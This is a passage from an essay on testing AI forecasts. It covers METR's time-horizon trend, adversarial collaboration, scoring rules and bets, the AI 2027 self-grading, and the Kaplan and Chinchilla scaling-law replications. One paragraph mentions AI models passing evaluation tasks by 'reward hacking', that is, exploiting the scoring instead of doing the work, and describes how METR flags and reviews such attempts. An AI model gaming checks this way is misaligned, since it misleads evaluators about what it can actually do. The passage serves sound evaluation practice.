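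A little algebra suggests why the figure is so small. Call the person with the higher forecast *A* and the other *B*. Let *q_A* and *q_B* be the chances they give to "yes", and let *Δ_A* and *Δ_B* be how much higher their forecasts would be after "yes" than after "no". If the real chance of "yes" is halfway between theirs, and neither answer makes their forecasts change places, then

$$\text{expected narrowing} = \frac{q_A - q_B}{2}\,(\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$$

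To narrow a gap, two people must therefore expect different answers to a question, and the answer must matter to them. If they gave chances of 40% and 20%, and the answer changed their views by 10 points and 2 points respectively, the gap would narrow by 1.2 points, about as much as with the institute's question. Most of the disagreement between the institute's two groups was about the more distant future. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups also worried about different things, since the concerned group's best questions were mostly about making AI safe, and the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI seeking power.

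Disputes about capability trends should do much better on this measure. Suppose a defender gives a 70% chance, and a critic 10%, that AI will be able to do month-long programming jobs by the end of 2028. They commission a study of whether the time horizon on hand-judged work doubles in less than six months:

| | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 80% | 80% | 30% |
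| Critic | 20% | 40% | 2.5% |

Either answer narrows the 60-point gap, to 40 points after "yes" and 27.5 after "no". The expected narrowing is about 26 points. These numbers are invented, but a pair can work out their own in an afternoon, before paying for a study. The exercise can also keep them from expecting too much of the study. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for the risk of catastrophe, so even a perfect replication of METR's trend might not narrow the disagreement about that risk.

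### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

In July 2025, people from two opposing camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. One camp had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and the other had written *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes what they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, who had written neither work, brought the group together and wrote the paper's first draft, much as an arbiter would.

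All five authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would outscore the best people on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They all thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

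Most of these statements are consistent with almost any result. A benchmark that remains unsolved in 2028 doesn't contradict someone who thought a solution was possible, and reliable flight booking in 2027 doesn't contradict someone who would not have been surprised by failure. The article would have been easier to test if each author had given a probability for each event, because two people who both call something possible may have 15% and 70% in mind.

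The article contains one real test. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think this is more likely than not, and gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. But a negative answer would not come until 2035, too late to help anyone plan for the 2020s.

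An earlier test could come from their disagreement about benchmarks. Both camps believe high scores overstate how useful AI is in practice, but they disagree about how much. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen regard HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that benchmark success shows a job will be easy to automate. Each camp could predict the ratio of a model's horizon on HCAST to its horizon on a random sample of real research work, and how that ratio will change over a year.

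The authors said they were still working together on measures that would show which future is approaching. In 2026 people were still arguing about which measures should count. In an exchange on Second Thoughts about how well *AI 2027* was holding up, a critic objected that an overall score of 65% of the predicted pace mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The critic wrote that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's "uplift" was only 17% of what they had predicted, though the leading companies' revenue was at 80%. The two camps would have had less to argue about if they had agreed in 2025 on how to weight these measures.

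Near-term disagreements may be easier to find now than they were at the workshop. Lifland and the other AI Futures Project forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. If Kapoor and Narayanan still expect slow progress towards that kind of autonomy, the two groups disagree about what will happen next year.

### Why it rarely happens

There seems to be no published adversarial collaboration on METR's trend, although informal versions have worked. For example, Moss added older models to test a METR commenter's guess, but collecting new data requires much more from both sides.

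Most critics of the trend write in their own time, as Witkin did, while METR's staff are paid to work on it. A critic who joins a study gives up weeks of work for shared credit on one article, and risks being publicly wrong. Paying for eighty hours of critics' work at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, less than 1% of what the specimen study would spend on timing people. The source of the money also matters. Open Philanthropy funded the institute's project on AI risk, and its staff also recommended concerned participants. In a study of METR's trend, the arbiter should hold the money and pay both sides the same whatever the result.

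Access to data is harder to arrange. METR has good reason to keep its tasks private, but a critic can hardly endorse tasks that only METR has read. The arbiter could hold all the tasks and show the critic a random sample in confidence. If 20 of 200 tasks were flawed, a critic who read a random 20 would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one flawed task. The critic also needs a way to check the results. In the collaboration on happiness, Killingsworth supplied and analysed the data, and Arslan could later check only aggregated figures because the raw data were not public. The consciousness study avoided this problem by having neutral teams hold and analyse the data.

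Vagueness is the most stubborn obstacle because no result could refute a critic who calls the graph meaningless or a defender who says that growth is "similar" in other domains. Forecasting Research Institute staff found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. They think this is probably because people trust their peers' reasoning, but people may also find it hard to change sides alone. Recruiting two or three people from each camp would help in either case. It would also keep one critic from representing all of them when critics disagree, as Witkin and Lewis do about experts' times.

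If a well-known critic refuses, the arbiter can invite someone else who holds the same view, or write the prediction from the critic's published work and ask the critic for corrections by a set date. The critic may later disown the prediction, but readers would still learn that the critic declined a chance to name a number. It is also useful to know if any of METR's defenders declined.

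## Scoring the result and agreeing what counts as an answer

Even when both sides have named a number, the result will usually land between the two. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 5 hours today. Side A expects 40 hours in a year, which is three doublings, and Side B expects 10 hours, which is one. A year later, the replicator measures 27 hours. That is closer to Side A's forecast but might still be weak evidence.

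The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one side's prediction than under the other's. If both forecasts are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with the same standard deviation *σ*, then

$$\ln(\text{likelihood ratio}) = \frac{(\mu_A - \mu_B)(x - m)}{\sigma^2}$$

All values here are in doublings from the starting point. The forecasts *μ_A* and *μ_B* are 3 and 1, their midpoint *m* is 2, and the result *x* is 2.43. The standard deviation covers both the forecasters' uncertainty and measurement error.

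If *σ* is 1.2 doublings, the result favours Side A by only about 1.8 to 1. Someone who had given the two sides equal chances should now give Side A 65%. If *σ* is 0.5, the same 27 hours favours Side A by about 32 to 1, and that person should give Side A 97%.

The larger value is realistic for METR's recent measurements. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, and combining this with a forecast uncertainty of 0.75 doublings gives a total of 1.2. At that level, even a result of exactly 40 hours would favour Side A by only 4 to 1, so whether a replication can settle the disagreement depends largely on precision.

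To compare more than two forecasts, a judge can give each one a logarithmic score:

$$S = \log_2 f(x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the forecast's probability density at the actual result. The difference between two scores is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a lead of 1 means that the result was twice as probable under the better forecast. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of −0.88 by saying 70%, but −1.35 by exaggerating to 95%.

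### Scoring a critic who expects only noise

A critic who says that METR's graph carries no information about next year's horizon can express that view as a very wide forecast, since almost any horizon should then be possible. The table adds a sceptic of this kind to the example. The sceptic's forecast is centred on 20 hours with a standard deviation of 3 doublings, so its 95% range runs from 20 minutes to nearly 1,200 hours. Sides A and B keep a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings.

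| Result | Side A's score | Side B's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | −11.9 | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| 27 hours | −1.3 | −6.3 | −2.9 |
| 100 hours | −5.4 | −32.2 | −3.3 |

If the result is 27 hours, the sceptic's forecast loses to Side A's by about 3 to 1 and beats Side B's by 10 to 1. If the result is 100 hours, the sceptic's forecast beats both. A narrow forecast beats the sceptic's only if the result falls within roughly a factor of two of it, and even an exactly correct one wins by only about 6 to 1. A defender who wants to refute the sceptic therefore needs several successes. The ratios from those successes can be multiplied only if the errors are independent, which they are not when all the results come from one task suite.

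Side B's score of −32.2 shows how severely this scoring rule penalizes overconfidence. If Side B had put 5% of its forecast on the sceptic's wide range, it would have scored about −8.

The sceptic or the judge has to choose the width beforehand. Some sceptics will object that they do have expectations about AI, based on other evidence. A replicator could test their claim by randomly dividing forecasters into two groups and showing METR's graph to only one. If the graph carries no information, both groups should score equally well. This would work only with forecasters who had not already seen the graph, who may be hard to find.

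### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's January forecast of METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 can be scored this way, because it gave a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Cotra explained in March that the long-run trend had implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that the median was raised to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. After METR measured Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it.

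Cotra had noticed the measurement problem in January, writing that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately and that these would change the mix somewhat. But the forecast didn't say what to do about it. Three reasonable resolution rules give three different verdicts:

| Resolution rule | Horizon | Position in the January forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon that the 1.1 suite can measure reliably | 16 hours at most | 23rd percentile or lower |
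| Longest horizon that METR reports on any suite | 27 hours, as of November | 58th percentile |
| True horizon on tasks like those in the 1.1 suite | Over 100 hours, on Cotra's March guess | 99th percentile or higher |

The forecast was too high under the first rule, almost exactly right under the second and far too low under the third. The second rule fits the original wording best, since Cotra was predicting a figure that METR would report. Under that rule, Cotra was wrong in March to call the January forecast much too conservative. But the 27-hour figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported comes from new, harder tasks, and the same models might have a longer horizon on tasks like the old ones. If the new figure is as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6, it favours the January forecast over an equally wide forecast centred on 100 hours by only about 3 to 1.

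A second forecast that Cotra made on the same day was too low. Cotra's median for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169, up from 154. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra, then the leading model, a score of 166. By 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the forecast, and GPT-6 Astra at 169 instead of 166. A three-point change in one model's score equals more than two months of progress at the pace Cotra was extrapolating, so a forecast that uses this index should say which edition counts.

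### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

In February 2026, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a pace, where 1 means it moved as fast as predicted. Overall, progress on the quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The forecasters predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

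The project deserves credit for publishing a spreadsheet of every prediction and outcome, but it had to make several scoring choices after it knew the results. For example, it averaged within categories first. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, or 84% using the median. The project rejected that method because seven of the 15 were about computing power. This is a good reason, but the project could have given it in April 2025.

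The score for the time horizon forecast depends on which curve is treated as the project's prediction. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph the project first shared, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from the same model.

Scoring is also difficult when the estimated starting point changes. The scenario predicted AI's "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up research and development. AI Futures Project later decided that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about equal to its old estimate for the beginning. In a reply to a reader, the project said that this arguably made the 17% grade for uplift unfairly harsh, because uplift had grown a good deal during the year. When a critic cited the grade as if it described the level of uplift, one of the forecasters answered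 that it described the pace, and that the revised starting point was the main reason the grade was so low.

Cotra had a similar problem with a forecast of AI companies' revenue in 2025. Cotra predicted $17 billion by multiplying a survey's 2024 figure of $4.5 billion, but the outcome was $30.5 billion. A friend of Cotra's put the 2024 figure at about $6.4 billion, and the same multiplier would then have given $24 billion, a much smaller miss. Forecasters should say whether they are predicting a level or a growth rate, and what happens if someone revises the baseline.

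By August, the grade for *AI 2027* had risen. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that reality was moving 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario. They also said they now preferred to use coding uplift to forecast when AI will automate coding, because nobody knows what time horizon automation would require. Uplift is harder to measure, though. They cite a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was biased downwards, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that gave an average of 4 times. Their simple model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, going from 1.04 to 4 would take 31 months, so a prediction about uplift is of little use unless the forecaster names the study that will measure it.

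Reviews of many forecasts can also reach opposite conclusions. *2025 in AI predictions* found that notable predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the opposite for the 18 months to October 2026. For example, most members of one forecasting panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached three hours in April, on the 1.1 suite. The first review collected striking public statements, which come mostly from people who expect a lot from AI, as it acknowledges. Todd relied more on surveys that put the same questions to everyone, a fairer sample. But progress also sped up between the two periods, so both reviews could be right.

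### When a failed prediction proves nothing

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They test it together with auxiliary assumptions about such things as their instruments. If a theory *T* and the assumptions *A*₁ to *A_n* together predict an observation *O*, then

$$(T \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg O \Rightarrow \neg(T \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n)$$

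When a predicted observation fails to appear, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction must be false, but logic alone can't determine which. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their others. For example, if Side A predicts 40 hours and measures 10, it can keep its estimate of the doubling time and blame the elicitation.

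Blaming an assumption is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unknown planet, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for such rescues. A good one predicts something new, and at least some of what it predicts turns out to be true. An empty one only explains away the failure. Both planets were legitimate proposals because astronomers could look for them, but only Neptune succeeded. The usual excuses in the time-horizon dispute can make new predictions too:

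| Excuse | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The testers elicited too little | A larger computing budget lengthens new models' horizons more than old ones' |
| Companies held back their best models | The next few releases land above the trend |
| The models had memorised the tasks | They do worse on private tasks of the same kind and length |
| The hours on a new suite are harder | Old models also have shorter horizons on it |

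The corrected curve from *AI 2027* passes the first half of Lakatos's test because it predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. It seems to be failing the second half. November's 50% horizon of 27 hours suggests an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 7 hours, based on the usual ratio between the two in METR's results. The harder tasks and the companies' unreleased models may explain part of the gap, but the predicted horizon is at least 17 times the estimated one. In the project's newer model, a version of the scenario reaches a horizon of about a year by the same date, so a reader asked which of the two was the prediction.

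Forecasters also change their assumptions when no prediction has failed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. The change is reasonable, but anyone scoring such a forecast needs to know the threshold as well as the doubling time.

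Each side can limit its excuses by saying beforehand how likely a fault is. Suppose Sides A and B agree that there is a 10% chance of a fault that could produce almost any result, and each puts 10% of its forecast on the sceptic's wide range. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the result of 27 hours then favours Side A by about 16 to 1 instead of 32 to 1. Side B can't treat a fault as the obvious explanation after losing, because it gave faults only a 10% chance.

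### Writing the resolution rule

A resolution rule specifies which observation counts for which side, and by what date. The two sides can derive it from the likelihood ratio. If they want a ratio of at least 10 to 1 before either claims support, and the standard deviation is 0.5 doublings, results between about 16 and 24.5 hours are inconclusive.

| Horizon after a year | Agreed conclusion |
|---|---|
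| Below 5 hours | Both forecasts were too high |
| 5 to 16 hours | Side A stops extrapolating a four-month doubling time |
| 16 to 24.5 hours | Neither side claims support |
| 24.5 to 80 hours | Side B stops extrapolating a 12-month doubling time |
| Above 80 hours | Both forecasts were too low |

The outer rows are there because a likelihood ratio only compares two forecasts. A horizon of 200 hours would favour Side A enormously, even though its forecast would be wrong by a factor of five.

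If one side is right, this study has about a 7% chance of ending in the inconclusive zone. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the zone would run from 6 to 63 hours, which includes both forecasts, and the chance of ending in it would be about 70%. The two sides should do this calculation before they spend any money.

They also need to fix the analysis in advance, because small choices can move a result across a boundary. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%. A reduction of that size would lower a 27-hour result to 23 or 24 hours, changing a win for Side A to a draw.

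METR warns readers not to treat its results page as a complete record of the most capable models, so a scoring rule based on the longest horizon listed there by a given date could miss some of them. After the update of 8 May 2026, the page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, so a model released in December might miss a deadline at the end of the year. A rule that depends on someone else's measurements should therefore specify what happens if they arrive late or never.

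Some questions will still need a judge, such as whether a model passed a task by "reward hacking", which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, then several people review them. In a disputed study, the judge should rule on these attempts without knowing which model made them. The sides should choose the judge before the study starts and agree not to appeal.

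The test should be void if it fails certain checks. For example, the two sides could agree to discard the result if a downloadable model's horizon has moved by more than half a doubling since its first run, or if many attempts failed because the computing budget ran out. Whoever applies these checks should do so before seeing the main result, since otherwise the losing side will find reasons to discard it. A void test counts for neither side, and the two sides should specify in the plan who pays for a second attempt.

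People who grade predictions on their own can adopt part of this. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It judges three on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can hold the grader to it.

### Bets and prediction markets

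A bet gives people a reason to make a prediction precise, because neither side will put up money on a vague one. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several examples. Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at odds of 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour, that within five years AI will produce number theory papers good enough for a top journal at a cost of at most $100,000 each. The bet favours Besiroglu if the chance of this is above 25% and Litt if it is below. Another bet, for $1,000, depends on whether Litt says at the end of 2030 that AI has generated any interesting mathematical research. Naming a judge makes this bet workable even though "interesting" is very vague.

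By contrast, the same review graded a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It judged the prediction "false in the relevant sense" because it did not consider the number of lines a relevant measure. Someone betting against the prediction would probably have asked at the start whether lines were the right measure.

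A yes-or-no bet works poorly for a measured quantity. If Sides A and B bet $1,000 on whether the horizon will exceed 20 hours, a result of 21 hours pays as much as one of 40, although 21 is hardly evidence for either side. They could instead agree that Side B pays Side A $1,000 for every doubling above 20 hours, and Side A pays Side B the same for every halving below. A result of 21 hours would then cost Side B $70, and 27 hours would cost $433. When both forecasts are equally wide, this payment is proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so stronger evidence means a larger payment. They should also cap the payment so that neither side risks more than it can afford.

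Long bets also tie up money. If both sides hand over $1,000 for five years and could have earned 7% a year elsewhere, neither side expects to gain unless it is at least 70% sure of winning. Many real disagreements are milder than that. Keeping the stakes in an investment fund solves this problem. People who expect AI to transform the economy soon may also care less about money they would receive afterwards, so their refusal to bet doesn't show that they are insincere.

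Prediction markets let many people bet on the same question, and the price gives outsiders a running forecast. But traders are predicting how the judge will rule, and the judge may not have decided yet. On one play-money market about *AI 2027*, the creator clarified in October 2025 that a question about revenue in 2026 meant the total for the calendar year, not the annualised rate at the end of it. If revenue grows fivefold during a year, the total is about half the annualised rate in December, so traders who had assumed the question meant the year-end rate were forecasting the wrong quantity.

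Someone who loses money on a bet or in a market can blame bad luck and keep making the same argument. A small bet is still a useful addition to a signed table of conclusions, because it gives both sides a reason to read the table carefully before they sign. METR's staff and employees of AI companies should stay out of any such bet or market, since they may know the results early or be able to influence them.

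## Past replications of scaling laws and sudden jumps in ability

Two older disputes about AI trends went through several replications without a signed resolution rule. Researchers have largely settled how to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data, but they still disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

### How large to make a model

Training a language model takes roughly this many arithmetic operations:

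$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. With a fixed budget *C*, a company can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. The best choice gives the lowest loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best size grows as a power of the budget:

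$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{1-a}$$

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.73. By that estimate, a company with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. The paper said that "big models may be more important than big data." Developers then built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

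Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent as 0.50 by picking the best model at each point along the training curves, 0.49 by finding the best model size for each of nine fixed compute budgets, and 0.46 by fitting a formula to all the results. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and training data should grow equally fast.

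The two laws differ more as compute budgets grow. At 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's law gives a best size of 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives 2.9 billion. At the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Kaplan's law gives about 485 billion and Hoffmann's gives about 67 billion.

At 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of each recommended size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. At Gopher's budget, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

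The smaller test is cleaner because it compared the model sizes the two laws predicted and kept the rest of the training the same. In the larger test, Gopher was well below the size Kaplan's law gives, and the team also changed the training algorithm for Chinchilla. Still, Chinchilla did better than Gopher, a model four times its size, on nearly every task. The two tests made a strong case for training smaller models on more text, but they didn't explain why Kaplan and colleagues found a different exponent.

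### Tracing the gap between 0.73 and 0.50

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from Kaplan and colleagues' because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so models that stopped training early never reached the low rates that would have improved them. This was a reasonable guess, but two replications in June 2024 found that the schedule explained very little of the difference.

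One of them, by Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found most of the answer in how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embeddings, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. Pearce and Song fitted a formula for the total, where *N* is the count without embeddings:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

When *N* is 70 billion, the embeddings add only 0.3%. When *N* is 10 million, they make up half of the model.

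Leaving out embedding parameters makes the best model size seem to grow too fast with compute at small scales. Suppose that Hoffmann's law is right and the best model for some budget has 1 million parameters outside its embeddings, or 5.7 million in total. With ten times the budget, the best total is 3.2 times larger, or 18.2 million, of which about 8.5 million are outside the embeddings. If only those are counted, the model grows 8.5-fold and compute grows 27-fold, since the training text also grows 3.2-fold. The exponent then appears to be ln 8.5 / ln 27, or 0.65, instead of 0.50. Using this count of compute to choose the best model raises the exponent further.

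Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training runs over Kaplan's range of model sizes. When they left out embedding parameters, as Kaplan had, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters, but 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The same training runs could therefore support either Hoffmann's law or Kaplan's, depending on which parameters were counted.

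In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used over 900 training runs to reproduce Kaplan's result and then correct one thing at a time. They started from 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text a model processes in each training step). The adjustment had lowered it to 0.73.

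| Training and counting method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also counts the final layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortens the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also lowers the learning rate to suit each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tunes each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction of the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute this layer uses, which is a large share of the total in a small model.

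Kaplan and colleagues used a 3,000-step warmup, during which the learning rate rises from zero, for every model. Small models needed extra text just to finish the warmup, so the best amount of text looked too large at small compute budgets and then seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The last correction was to batch size and other settings. With Kaplan's fixed batch size, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

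The two replications disagree somewhat about how much counting matters. Pearce and Song find that it explains nearly all of the gap, but in Porian's table it explains only about half or less. This is partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, which already included an adjustment for batch size. They also considered much smaller models, where the embeddings matter more.

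Both teams knew the number they were trying to reach, and a researcher who knows the target can keep making corrections until the exponent is 0.50 and then stop. Porian and colleagues had some protection against this. They tuned their settings on RefinedWeb alone, and the same settings gave an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2. Two of the corrections also lowered the loss of small models, so they were improvements regardless of their effect on the exponent. A larger model also had the loss that their trend predicted. One weakness is that they tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's ratio, though they estimate that this made little difference.

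### An error in one Chinchilla estimate

Hoffmann's third estimate, 0.46, was a little lower than the other two. It came from a formula for the loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The constant *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to check the fit, but Hoffmann and colleagues had published a scatter plot of their runs, with each point coloured by loss, and not the underlying data. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the positions and colours from the graphics file and recovered the data for 245 runs.

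Their own fit to 240 of these runs, which excluded five outliers, gave an exponent of 0.51 rather than 0.46. Despite this small difference, the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter and the new one about 20. Hoffmann's first two methods also implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla.

The published confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, was also suspiciously narrow. It would have taken about 600,000 training runs to get, and the team had about 400. One of Hoffmann's lead authors then confirmed that the problem arose because the team had averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up, and with its settings the fitting software stopped before it reached the best fit. The paper also rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the last term of the formula by about 13% for a typical dataset.

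The correction strengthened Hoffmann's main conclusion, because all three methods now agreed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much various changes would shift the results and confirmed the original advice. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) treats the discrepancy between the two laws as resolved.

The exact ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain. Besiroglu's fit allows anything from 4 to 40 at 10²⁶ operations or more. The Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed this to the quality of the text, but Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek reused some of the text. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) says Hoffmann's second method has systematic biases and cites a new critique of it.

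*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both laws. On one large set of runs, its errors were less than half of Chinchilla's for models somewhat larger, or trained on somewhat more text, than those in the fit, but it was hardly better on the most distant predictions. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) warns that if every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and the amount of text grow together, so it is hard to tell which of them lowered the loss.

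Many developers now deliberately train on more data per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has millions of users. This doesn't contradict Hoffmann and colleagues, who sought the lowest loss for a given training budget.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Both laws predict a model's loss, not what it can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent examples. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

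GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at that size. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a model with a similar design, which beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

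*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which won an award at the NeurIPS conference, argued that sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring, which requires the whole answer to be right, the expected score is *p*¹⁰. The table shows five hypothetical models, each ten times as large as the last.

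| Model | Tokens correct | Average wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model makes one fewer mistake than the last, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the second model has a 55% chance of getting none right, so it may seem unable to do the task at all.

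Errors also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If its error rate halves, it has the same chance of completing 138. If task length were proportional to the number of steps, a steady halving of the error rate would therefore appear as a steady doubling of the time horizon.

According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on addition problems and found that scores rose gradually with model size when partly correct answers received credit. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

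Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They measured loss on six of the tasks and found that it fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long, exactly correct answers.

### Jumps that a smoother score does not remove

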